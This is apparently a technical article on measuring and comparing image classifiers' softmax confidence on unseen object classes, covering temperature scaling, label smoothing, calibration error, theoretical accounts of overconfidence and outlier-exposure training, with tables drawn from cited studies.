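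The simplest case has $K = 1{,}000$ classes, one logit at $a$ and the other 999 at 0, so that $c_T = 1/(1 + 999e^{-a/T})$. Let a fork have $a = 10$ and a teapot $a = 14$:

| Temperature | Confidence on the fork ($a = 10$) | Confidence on the teapot ($a = 14$) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.440 | 0.919 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.523 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.07 |

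The network's confidence on the fork image is high at $T = 1$ and lower at $T = 2$, although what it has learned about forks is the same in both rows.

The teapot ranks above the fork at every temperature, but the gap between them, shown in the last column, grows more than tenfold from $T = 1$ to $T = 1.5$ and then shrinks. Two histograms can therefore overlap less, and their means can differ more, without any improvement in the ordering.

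### When temperature changes the ordering

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so one might expect temperature to leave it alone, as squaring every confidence does. With two classes it does leave it alone, because confidence then depends on a single gap. With more classes, each image has several gaps, and the temperature determines how much each one counts. Here are two images from a 1,000-class network:

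| Logits | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.02$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, and 998 at −10 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.605 |
| 8, and 999 at 0 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 0.718 | 0.052 |

If the first image is a fork and the second a teapot, the ordering is right at $T = 1$ and wrong at $T = 1.02$. The first image has one class close behind the top class and 998 far behind. The second has none close behind, but its 999 other classes are near enough to take a large share of the probability once the temperature rises.

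The two extremes show what is going on. At very low temperatures, almost all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up, so confidence ranks images by the gap between the top two logits. That gap is 1 for the first image and 8 for the second. At very high temperatures, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and confidence becomes

$$c_T \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\hat{k}} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

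where $\bar{z}$ is the image's average logit. Images are then ranked by how far the top logit exceeds the average, which is about 20 for the first image and 8 for the second.

I constructed this pair to be extreme. On real images the effect can be small, as it was when the epinet study tuned temperatures on ImageNet. AUROC varies much less with temperature than the level of confidence does, but a paper that reports AUROC should still give the temperature.

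### Training methods that lower confidence everywhere

Some training methods also lower a classifier's confidence on nearly every image, without any change to the temperature. Label smoothing is the clearest example. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give the correct class a target of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ from the correct class's target and spreads it evenly over the other classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.9 and each other class about 0.0001.

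With hard labels, a network can always reduce its loss on a correctly classified training image by widening the gap between the top logit and the rest. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the outputs equal the targets, at a gap of log(0.9/0.0001), or about 9.1, and any wider gap increases it. This limit applies to every training image, so the network learns nothing specific to forks from it.

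Mixup works differently but also reduces confidence. A picture blended from 70% teapot and 30% spatula has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so the network trains on many pictures for which full confidence would be wrong. CutMix, a related method, pastes part of one picture into another and splits the label in proportion to area.

Krothapalli and Abbott (2020), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, went further with adaptive label smoothing, which sets the target for each training image according to the size of the object. If a dog fills 30% of the image, the target for "dog" is 0.3. They wanted to correct a side effect of random cropping, a standard step in which the network trains on random portions of each image. A crop can miss the dog entirely and still be labelled "dog", which encourages the network to recognise dogs by their surroundings, such as a park.

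They trained a ResNet-50 in several ways on the same 528,000 ImageNet pictures, masked so that each showed a single object, and tested on the ordinary validation set:

| Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean when right | Mean when wrong | ECE (100 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.680 | 0.766 | 0.868 | 0.549 | 0.088 |
| CutMix | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.477 | 0.032 |
| Label smoothing | 0.687 | 0.647 | 0.756 | 0.407 | 0.051 |
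| Adaptive label smoothing | 0.648 | 0.478 | 0.604 | 0.246 | 0.186 |

Adaptive smoothing lowered mean confidence from 0.77 to 0.48, while accuracy fell by only about three points. The network went from being overconfident by about 0.09 on average with hard labels to being underconfident by 0.17, and its calibration error doubled. Krothapalli and Abbott accept this because they want confidence to reflect the size of the object instead of the chance of being right. By their measure, objects fill 49% of the average validation image, which is very close to the network's mean confidence of 0.48.

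Most of the reduction applied to right and wrong predictions alike. Confidence fell by 0.30 on wrong predictions and by 0.26 on right ones, so the two groups were only slightly further apart than before. This network would very likely be less confident on forks than the hard-label network, and someone who saw only the fork results could easily conclude that its confidence was a better guide to when it is wrong.

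A drop in confidence can also correct overconfidence. On the full ImageNet training set, CutMix lowered mean confidence from 0.83 to 0.77 and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.8%. The hard-label network had been too confident, and CutMix removed most of the excess.

Krothapalli and Abbott also tested pictures from which they had removed every labelled object, filling the holes with the average colour. Mean confidence was 0.30 with hard labels, 0.21 with label smoothing, 0.20 with CutMix and 0.02 with adaptive smoothing. They describe the last figure as an order-of-magnitude improvement. Some of that improvement is probably real, because their training gives crops without an object a nearly uniform target. But a general drop in confidence can also produce a large ratio at the low end. In the first table of this section, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ roughly halves the teapot's confidence and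 divides the fork's by more than seven. The adaptive network was somewhat underconfident on these pictures, since it labelled 4.7% of them correctly from the background alone but had a mean confidence of only 2%.

The histograms in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* raise the same difficulty. This variant gives more of the smoothed probability to similar classes, so a picture of a dolphin has a higher target for "seal" than for "rose". This variant and mixup did best at avoiding high confidence on Tiny-ImageNet, but the same networks' calibration errors on CIFAR-100 put that result in a different light:

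| Training of the CIFAR-100 network | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 12.2% |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 2.3% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 2.8% |
| Mixup | 2.3% |
| Class-similarity smoothing (word-based version) | 0.7% |

The hard-label network was badly overconfident on its own classes, so its high confidence on Tiny-ImageNet is not surprising. The discussion of the histograms compares it with the three other training methods. A more useful comparison would be between class-similarity smoothing and the hard-label network after temperature scaling, which removes most of that network's calibration error without retraining. If class-similarity smoothing still had lower confidence on Tiny-ImageNet, general overconfidence could not explain much of the difference.

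### Recalibrating before a comparison

To compare classifiers fairly, we can give each one its own temperature, fitted only on ID validation images:

1. Split the ID validation images at random. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 20% of ImageNet's validation set to fit the temperature and the other 80% for their results, which makes 10,000 and 40,000 images.
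2. On the smaller part, find the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p_y(T)$, where $y$ is the correct class.
3. Divide the logits of all the remaining ID images *and* all the OOD images by that $T$.
4. On the remaining ID images, check that mean confidence is close to accuracy and that ECE has fallen.
5. Redraw both histograms and recompute the summaries.

In the example of the teapot and the fork, suppose the temperature fitted on the validation images is $T = 1.5$. The recalibrated confidences are then 0.92 and 0.44. If someone had halved all the logits beforehand to make the network look less confident, the fitted temperature would be 0.75 and the recalibrated confidences would be the same. Recalibration removes any difference that is only in the scale of the logits. A network trained with adaptive smoothing would probably need a temperature below 1, so recalibration would raise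 its confidence, including on forks.

The forks must stay out of step 2 because minimising their calibration error would push the temperature up without limit. ObjectNet's licence also prohibits using its known classes in that step. Minderer and colleagues avoided a subtler leak when they tested on distorted copies of ImageNet pictures, by leaving out the copies of any picture they had used to fit the temperature.

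*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that the standard fit in step 2 usually leaves confidence too high when there are many classes. The loss depends on the probability of the *correct* class, while the histogram shows the probability of the *predicted* class. For example, a classifier might be wrong with confidence 0.9 on two images, giving the correct class a probability of 0.05 on one and 0.0001 on the other. The loss would be 3.0 for the first and 9.2 for the second, although the confidence is equally misplaced in both.

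The paper's remedy is to treat calibration as a single yes-or-no question, whether the prediction is correct. With $b = 1$ for a correct prediction and $b = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss becomes

$$-\bigl(b \log c_T + (1-b)\log(1-c_T)\bigr)$$

Both pictures now have a loss of 2.3. For wrong predictions with confidence above 0.5, this loss also has a larger gradient with respect to the temperature than the standard loss does. If mean confidence is still well above accuracy in step 4, it makes sense to refit $T$ with this loss next, because the histogram uses only confidence. More elaborate methods fit separate parameters for each class. The same paper found that some of these methods overfit when there are many classes, and that calibrating each class separately can change the predicted label.

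The check in step 4 needs the mean confidence as well as the ECE, because ECE has no sign. An ECE of 8% could mean that a classifier is eight points too confident or eight points too cautious, and these have opposite effects on the histogram for forks. ECE also depends on the number of bins. For Krothapalli and Abbott's label-smoothed network on ImageNet-V2, it was 0.108 with 100 bins and 0.048 with 15. With few images per bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance alone, which raises the ECE. Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins could even reverse the relationship between accuracy and ECE within one family of networks, so classifiers should be compared with the same bins and the same number of images.

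### How well calibrated ImageNet classifiers are

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) made the need for recalibration widely known. As Minderer and colleagues summarise it, the paper found that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and calibration could deteriorate even while accuracy improved. Guo and colleagues also found that temperature scaling corrected much of the miscalibration.

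Such a correction may not hold on distorted images, as Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019. They also found that the best methods on clean images were not always the best on distorted ones.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families, before and after temperature scaling. They saw no continuing trend towards overconfidence, because the newest families were accurate and well calibrated. These families included vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolution, the sliding-filter operation at the core of a ResNet. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ImageNet but usually better calibrated on distorted images.

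Before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT (a family of large ResNets) overlapped in accuracy and calibration error. Afterwards the families separated, and at any given accuracy ViT was better calibrated than BiT. General over- or underconfidence had hidden some of the differences between them. The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the gap. One BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 after scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. The paper concluded that architecture probably plays a major part.

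Minderer and colleagues were more optimistic about shifted data than Ovadia and colleagues. They found that the models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combination on several shifted sets. The two results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for improving uncertainty estimates, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared families of networks.

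In 2022, Pinto, Torr and Dokania, in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, disputed the idea that transformers are better. They argued that earlier comparisons had lacked an up-to-date convolutional network, and added ConvNeXt, which borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers. A selection of their results on publicly released networks:

| Network | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC on ImageNet-O |
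|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.0% | 3.5% | 0.65 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 86.6% | 2.4% | 0.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0% | 1.4% | 0.80 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 1.8% | 0.91 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 8.4% | 0.84 |

ViT has the lowest calibration error, as Minderer and colleagues also found. But Swin, another transformer, is much worse calibrated than ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. On four sets of shifted images, a Swin model had the lowest ECE on three and a ConvNeXt model on one. Pinto and colleagues concluded that neither type is better overall.

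I find their case against a simple rule about convolution convincing. It is less clear whether Swin is inherently worse calibrated than ConvNeXt, because their main comparison gives a single ECE for each released network, and temperature scaling might remove most of the difference. For someone plotting forks, the type of architecture is a poor guide to calibration, so each network needs its own check. Swin-B and ViT-L/16 are both transformers with an accuracy of about 84.5%, but one has more than four times the ECE of the other.

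### Calibration without separation

Confidence histograms can mislead even after recalibration. A calibrated classifier's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so two calibrated classifiers with accuracies of 60% and 88% have mean confidences of 0.60 and 0.88 on ID images. Suppose their mean confidences on forks are 0.45 and 0.60. The weaker classifier looks more uncertain, but its confidence dropped by 0.15 from ID images to forks, while the stronger one's dropped by 0.28. No temperature can correct this without spoiling the calibration of one of them.

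AUROC has the opposite bias and favours the stronger classifier. Suppose each classifier is more confident on every correctly labelled ID image than on any fork, but has the same spread of confidences on its ID mistakes as on forks, so its confidence can't distinguish a fork from an ordinary mistake. Each AUROC then equals the accuracy plus half the error rate, or 0.80 and 0.94 for the two classifiers. The stronger classifier scores higher only because it makes fewer mistakes. Plotting confidence separately for correctly and wrongly labelled ID images shows both effects.

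Calibration on in-distribution images doesn't guarantee that confidence separates them from out-of-distribution images. A classifier with 88% accuracy that assigns a confidence of 0.88 to every image is perfectly calibrated in distribution. But it also assigns 0.88 to every out-of-distribution image of a fork, so its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 0.5.

Real networks show a milder version of this. In the table above, BiT-R152x4 has nearly seven times the ECE of ViT-B/16, but their accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points and their AUROCs on ImageNet-O by at most 0.002. BiT-R50x1 is much better calibrated than BiT-R152x4 but separates ImageNet-O from ImageNet much less well. This comparison may be a little unfair to the smaller network, because ImageNet-O's images were selected using a ResNet-50. Even so, none of these AUROCs could have been predicted from the ECE.

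Pinto and colleagues also report that on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of known classes, most networks were more confident when wrong than when right, even though some of these networks had an ECE of only about 3%. They take this as evidence that low calibration error isn't enough. But a perfectly calibrated network can't show this pattern, because higher confidence then means a higher chance of being right. A network with a small calibration error can show it only if nearly all its confidences lie in a narrow range. That would be unusual for an ImageNet classifier, so I would want to see the result reproduced before using it to argue that low calibration error isn't enough, which the constant classifier already shows.

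### Whether the temperature carries over to new images

A temperature fitted on ImageNet makes confidence match accuracy on ImageNet. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* that using it on other datasets assumes it will work there too. The odd angles and backgrounds in ObjectNet may reduce accuracy more than they reduce confidence, which would leave a recalibrated classifier still overconfident on those images.

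The assumption has some support. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* fitted temperatures on familiar validation images and tested them on unfamiliar ones, such as new breeds of dog for a cat-or-dog classifier. One of its measures is the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence, which should be below 1%. Without correction, the paper's gender classifier was 12 times as likely to be wrong at that confidence on faces from an age group missing from its training data as on faces from the age groups it was trained on. All the methods tested reduced confident errors. An ensemble of calibrated networks did best, and temperature scaling did best among the methods that add no computing time. These results don't show what happens on images of forks, because every unfamiliar image belonged to one of the classifier's classes.

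Salvador and colleagues try to adapt the temperature to the new images. They distort labelled ID images at several strengths and fit a temperature at each strength. They then give an unlabelled test set the temperature of the distorted set whose mean confidence is closest to its own. In their example, the test images were warped and the labelled ones pixelated, and the temperature chosen this way gave the lowest calibration error.

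This method would go wrong on unseen classes. If forks have a mean confidence of 0.44, the method treats them like pixelated ImageNet pictures with the same mean, of which the classifier might label 40% correctly. It would then lower the forks' mean confidence to about 0.40, although the true accuracy is 0. The forks and the ImageNet pictures would also have different temperatures, so their histograms could no longer share an axis or a threshold. A simpler version fits one temperature to all the distorted sets together, and Salvador and colleagues found it just as effective. It keeps the histograms comparable, though it may make the classifier underconfident on clean pictures.

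More recent evidence suggests that the level of confidence is an unreliable guide on natural photographs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting a network's accuracy on unlabelled images, using 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted datasets. Several of the ten rely on confidence. One measures how far mean confidence falls between the validation set and the new images, and another counts the share of new images above a threshold learned on ID data. Most of the ten worked well on artificial distortions but generally failed on natural shifts such as ObjectNet. If a fall in confidence reliably matched the fall in accuracy, the method that measures the fall in confidence should have done better.

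A researcher can check the assumption on ObjectNet's known classes, because their labels allow accuracy to be measured. Yu and colleagues used 18,574 ObjectNet images, about as many as the known classes should contain. Suppose a recalibrated classifier labels 29% of them correctly, as ResNet-152 did, but has a mean confidence of 0.45. It is overconfident by 0.16 on photographs of this kind even when the right class is one of its own. If its mean confidence on forks is 0.40, a good part of that confidence probably comes from the way the photographs look, and is weak evidence of how the classifier handles objects outside its classes.

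## Why confidence is high or low on unseen classes

A classifier can have a confidence of 0.95 on one unseen object and 0.10 on the next because of how the network turns each photograph into logits. A temperature that lowers confidence everywhere cannot explain this difference. Two theoretical accounts are relevant, and they seem to contradict each other. One is a proof that a common kind of network becomes almost certain on inputs far enough from its training data. The other is an explanation of why the same kind of network usually becomes less certain on unfamiliar photographs.

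### Inputs scaled up without limit

The proof by Hein and colleagues covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with 0, together with the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers. This includes an ordinary ResNet but not a vision transformer, because its attention layers use other kinds of functions.

Take almost any input $x$ and multiply every number in it by $\alpha$. The theorem says that confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows:

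$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The idea of the proof is that the network is linear far out:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it.
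2. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. With finitely many regions and no re-entry, it must eventually reach a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha (Vx)_k + a_k$, which is a straight line in $\alpha$. The class with the steepest line pulls away from all the others, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence near 1.

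The argument fails only if two classes tie for the steepest line. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which they consider a very weak condition. Two different rows can still give the same slope for particular inputs, but such inputs are so rare that the theorem holds for "almost any" $x$.

Suppose three classes have the logits $0.5\alpha + 1$, $0.3\alpha + 2$ and $0.1\alpha + 4$ in the last region:

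| $\alpha$ | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2.3, 4.1 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6, 5, 5 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 11, 8, 6 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 26, 17, 9 | 0.9999 |

Confidence first falls as the prediction changes from the third class to the first, then rises towards 1. A higher temperature only delays the rise, because a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant.

The softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, the bumps shrink to zero, the logits become equal, and the softmax confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

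Photographs do not test the theorem because their pixel values have a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1. If the brightest value in a picture of a fork is 0.8, we can multiply the picture by at most 1.25 and still have a valid image. The theorem guarantees that *some* multiplier $\alpha$ gives high confidence, but that $\alpha$ could be 1,000. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A fork photograph also differs from a spatula photograph in content, not scale, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a confidence of 0.97 on the fork.

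### How a network responds to missing features

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* reports that softmax confidence reaches AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99 in published tests, well above chance, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The paper attributes the modest success of softmax confidence to two tendencies of trained networks.

Both concern the last layer. By that point the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, the feature vector $z$. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$, and apart from a small constant its logit is

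$$w_k \cdot z = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors. A logit is therefore large when the feature vector is long and points in the direction of that class.

Training tends to give the weight vectors equal lengths and spread their directions evenly, with $\cos\theta = -1/(K-1)$ between any two vectors for $K$ classes. With three classes the vectors are 120 degrees apart, and with 1,000 they are almost perpendicular. The paper shows that this arrangement minimises the training loss under simplifying assumptions, and that real networks come close to it, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, point in more similar directions. An even spread leaves more room near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low, so an unfamiliar image is more likely to land there.

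To test whether the arrangement of the last-layer weights matters, researchers trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit, with those weights either frozen in various patterns or left free to train. Pictures of clothing served as the OOD images. Every pattern gave about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spread weights and the freely trained weights gave a high AUROC. Accuracy on known classes therefore did not predict which network would separate digits from clothing.

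The second habit is filtering. A deep network keeps the features that distinguish its classes and discards most other information. An unfamiliar object usually lacks many of those features, so its feature vector tends to be shorter. Where it does have some of them, they often occur in combinations that no known class shows, so the vector points between classes. Either change lowers confidence. With three evenly spread classes and weight vectors of length 1:

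| Feature vector | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length 6, towards the first class | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |
| Length 1, towards the first class | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |
| Length 6, halfway between two classes | 3, 3, −6 | 0.50 |

The length of the feature vector works like a temperature set separately for each image. Shortening the vector from 6 to 1 has the same effect as dividing the logits by 6. This also resolves the apparent conflict with the theorem, because multiplying an image's pixel values by a huge number makes the feature vector very long, while replacing a spatula with an unfamiliar object of ordinary brightness usually shortens it.

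The account also suggests why unusual photographs of *known* objects get low confidence. A feature may be missing because the object is new or because a teapot's spout points away from the camera, and the network's output can be the same in both cases. A researcher could record $\lVert z \rVert$ and the largest $\cos\theta_k$ with each confidence, then compare forks with ObjectNet's known classes. If $\lVert z \rVert$ is equally small for both groups, the low confidence on forks is probably due more to how they were photographed than to the object being new.

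### When an unseen object looks like a known class

Filtering makes an unseen object harder to detect when it has the same features that identify a known class. A fork with its tines hidden might produce almost the same feature vector as a spatula, and the classifier's confidence would then be just as high. Based on its diagnostic experiments, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* attributes more of the failures to this overlap than to the runaway extrapolation that the theorem describes. Networks with broad pretraining had less overlap.

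Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling a cat from an airplane or a truck does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the two animals' feature vectors largely overlapped. A detector that measured distance from the training features scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Softmax confidence is computed from the same features, so it can't recover a difference that they don't contain.

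Li and colleagues also estimated how much the features of ImageNet and OOD images still overlap in much larger networks. For each network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of feature vectors, using examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. Even for the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, this "oracle" fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is an estimate, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

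Confidence and similar scores performed close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures, which was treated as an unseen class. However, *In or Out?* found zebras among the striped images, and a network that confidently labels them as zebras is correct. Some of the apparent overlap in scores between seen and unseen classes may therefore reflect correct recognition.

### Graded difficulty across 525 classifiers

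Unseen classes differ greatly in how much they resemble known ones, so a single average can hide both easy and nearly hopeless cases. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* dealt with this in 2023 by sorting the unseen classes by difficulty. For each of 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, the procedure was:

1. Take the classes of ImageNet-21K that ImageNet-1K lacks. Remove broader, narrower and near-identical versions of the known classes, and any class with fewer than 200 images.
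2. Compute the classifier's mean confidence on 150 images of each remaining class.
3. Sort the classes by this mean, and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Choose eleven groups, from the lowest to the highest mean confidence, as difficulty levels 0 to 10.
5. For each level, use 50 *other* images per class to measure how well confidence separates them from ImageNet's validation images.

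Sorting and testing used separate images, so chance variation in the first 150 images does not directly affect the result. Detection worsened for every classifier as the level rose and was near chance at level 10.

Levels are defined separately for each classifier, so "level 5" is the middle of one classifier's range and may contain different classes for another. Across the classifiers, most unseen classes appeared at every level. Forks could be easy for one network and hard for another, so low confidence on forks in the first would not predict low confidence in the second. A few classes were hard for almost every classifier. For example, all the classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly pictures as monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble.

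The audit found ImageNet-1K objects in 38% of this benchmark's images. These objects affect the highest levels most, because pictures that show a known object tend to get high confidence, which moves their class up the difficulty scale. The near-chance result at level 10 is therefore probably too pessimistic, though truly unseen classes, such as the viceroys, can be that hard.

The paper compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training choice. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another network's class probabilities, improved detection most at nearly all levels above 3. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped more at levels 0 to 3, though the unseen test classes also come from that collection. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) independently supports distillation. Among ResNet-50s trained in several ways, softmax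 confidence detected OOD images best in the distilled network, whose accuracy was above 80%.

Among the 525 classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting unseen classes. The Spearman correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two rankings agree, was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it was only 0.34 to 0.43. The classifiers also differed in architecture, size and training data, so the correlation cannot show whether a more accurate version of the same network would be better at detecting unseen classes.

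### One architecture trained in 56 ways

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K, that differ only in how they were trained. It tests 21 scores for detecting out-of-distribution images, including softmax confidence, on eight out-of-distribution sets ranging from NINCO's hand-checked photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

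Averaged over all the scores, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Above that point, there was almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.08. Across all 56 networks the correlation was 0.04, so the seemingly general improvement among 525 mixed classifiers was absent when architecture and data were held fixed.

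Most of the low-accuracy networks had adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to make it misclassify them. This training reduced both accuracy and the gaps between logits, and detection by softmax confidence was much worse for these networks. The 2023 comparison found adversarial training irrelevant to detection. The two studies may have covered different strengths of adversarial training, since the milder versions in the 2026 study reduced accuracy only slightly.

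Mixup, CutMix and a modern training recipe with heavy regularisation raised accuracy but made the largest logits on ID and OOD images overlap more. The effect on detection was large for some recent detectors designed around the original ResNet-50, but negligible for one based on a generalised entropy of the softmax output. A user who retrains a network for accuracy therefore can't assume that detection will improve or even stay the same.

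Krumpl and colleagues also separated ID images by whether the network had labelled them correctly:

| Score | Correct vs wrong ID labels | Correct ID vs OOD | Wrong ID vs OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Distance to the nearest training features | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM (patterns of activity across many layers) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All the entries are AUROCs. Softmax confidence detects the network's mistakes on in-distribution (ID) images well, but it separates those mistakes from OOD images rather poorly. GRAM doesn't indicate whether the network has classified an ID image correctly, but it separates correctly and incorrectly classified ID images from OOD images equally well. Low confidence mostly indicates a likely error, whatever the cause, and the network's inner layers contain information that the final probability loses. The averages include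 digits and synthetic patterns, so GRAM's advantage might be smaller on forks.

The first row also shows roughly how much AUROC rises with accuracy. The overall AUROC is the average of 0.91 and 0.68, weighted by the shares of correct and wrong labels, so it is about 0.85 at 76% accuracy and about 0.86 at 80%.

### Can the geometry of the features predict detection?

If the arrangement of the feature vectors determines how confidence behaves, measuring that arrangement might replace the OOD test. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried something close to this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers on four collections of small images, using several training methods, and ranked 22 scores for detecting OOD images. They compared OOD images only with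 correctly labelled ID images, so flagging misclassified ID images did not improve a score's result.

Softmax-based scores were again among the best at finding ordinary mistakes. For the convolutional networks, the best scores on OOD sets close to the training data used the raw logits, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on more distant sets. The pattern was different for the fine-tuned transformers, and no family of scores was best throughout.

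The researchers measured geometry by neural collapse, the tendency of each class's feature vectors to bunch together while the classes spread out evenly. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* describes essentially the same arrangement. Networks with similar measurements tended to rank the scores similarly, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. A rule learned from one convolutional architecture could use the measurements to shortlist about eight scores for another. Choosing the best score on that shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between always using the strongest single score and the best possible result.

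Much of that advantage disappeared on 47 ImageNet models, where a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. The measurements help choose between scores, but they don't predict how confident a particular network will be on a particular object, such as a fork. Finding that out still requires running the network on images of the object.

### Training on outliers

A more direct way to get a low histogram is to train for one. Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known classes to the training set and pushes the network towards uniform output on them. If $x$ is a known-class image with label $y$ and $x'$ is an outlier, the loss is

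$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the average in the second term is at its lowest, 2.3, when every class gets 0.1. If one class gets 0.91 and the other nine get 0.01 each, it is about 4.2, so the network has a strong incentive to flatten its output.

The main choice in outlier training is where the outliers come from. Hein and colleagues used noise for half of each training batch. They found that confidence could stay high on images very close to the noise, so in a second version they searched around each noise image for the image on which the classifier was most confident, and trained on that. Other researchers use real photographs. This is difficult on ImageNet because the photographs must contain none of the 1,000 classes and must not overlap with the test set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a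 standard benchmark, leaves outlier training out of its ImageNet-1K comparison for this reason.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, avoid the search for outliers by making them from the training images. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Their method uses it to find pairs of training images whose blends should be ambiguous:

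1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, turns each training image into a short code $y_i$.
2. The method draws random points $z$, for example from a bell-shaped distribution, and assigns each to the code with the largest $\langle y_i, z\rangle + h_i$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. It adjusts the offsets $h_i$ until every code receives about the same share of the points.
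3. The assignment divides the space into cells, one per code. At the boundary between two cells, a tiny movement of $z$ switches it from one training image to another. The method keeps the boundaries where the two codes point in the most different directions.
4. For each such boundary, it mixes the two codes in proportions that depend on how close a random point is to the centre of each cell. With distances of 1 and 3, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.25.
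5. The autoencoder turns the mixed code back into an image, which usually has features of both originals.
6. The classifier trains on batches that are half ordinary images and half blends, with uniform output as the target for the blends.

The next table gives a selection of the results for two classifiers, in per cent. The figures are mean confidences, except in the last row:

| Images | CIFAR-10 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-10 classifier, with blends | CIFAR-100 classifier, ordinary | CIFAR-100 classifier, with blends |
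|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test images | 98.0 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| House numbers | 84.2 | 13.2 | 48.3 | 9.3 |
| Classrooms | 77.2 | 30.4 | 55.0 | 40.6 |
| Textures | 86.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 55.9 |
| The other CIFAR collection | 86.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 61.9 |
| *Test error* | 5.8 | 7.5 | 23.0 | 27.7 |

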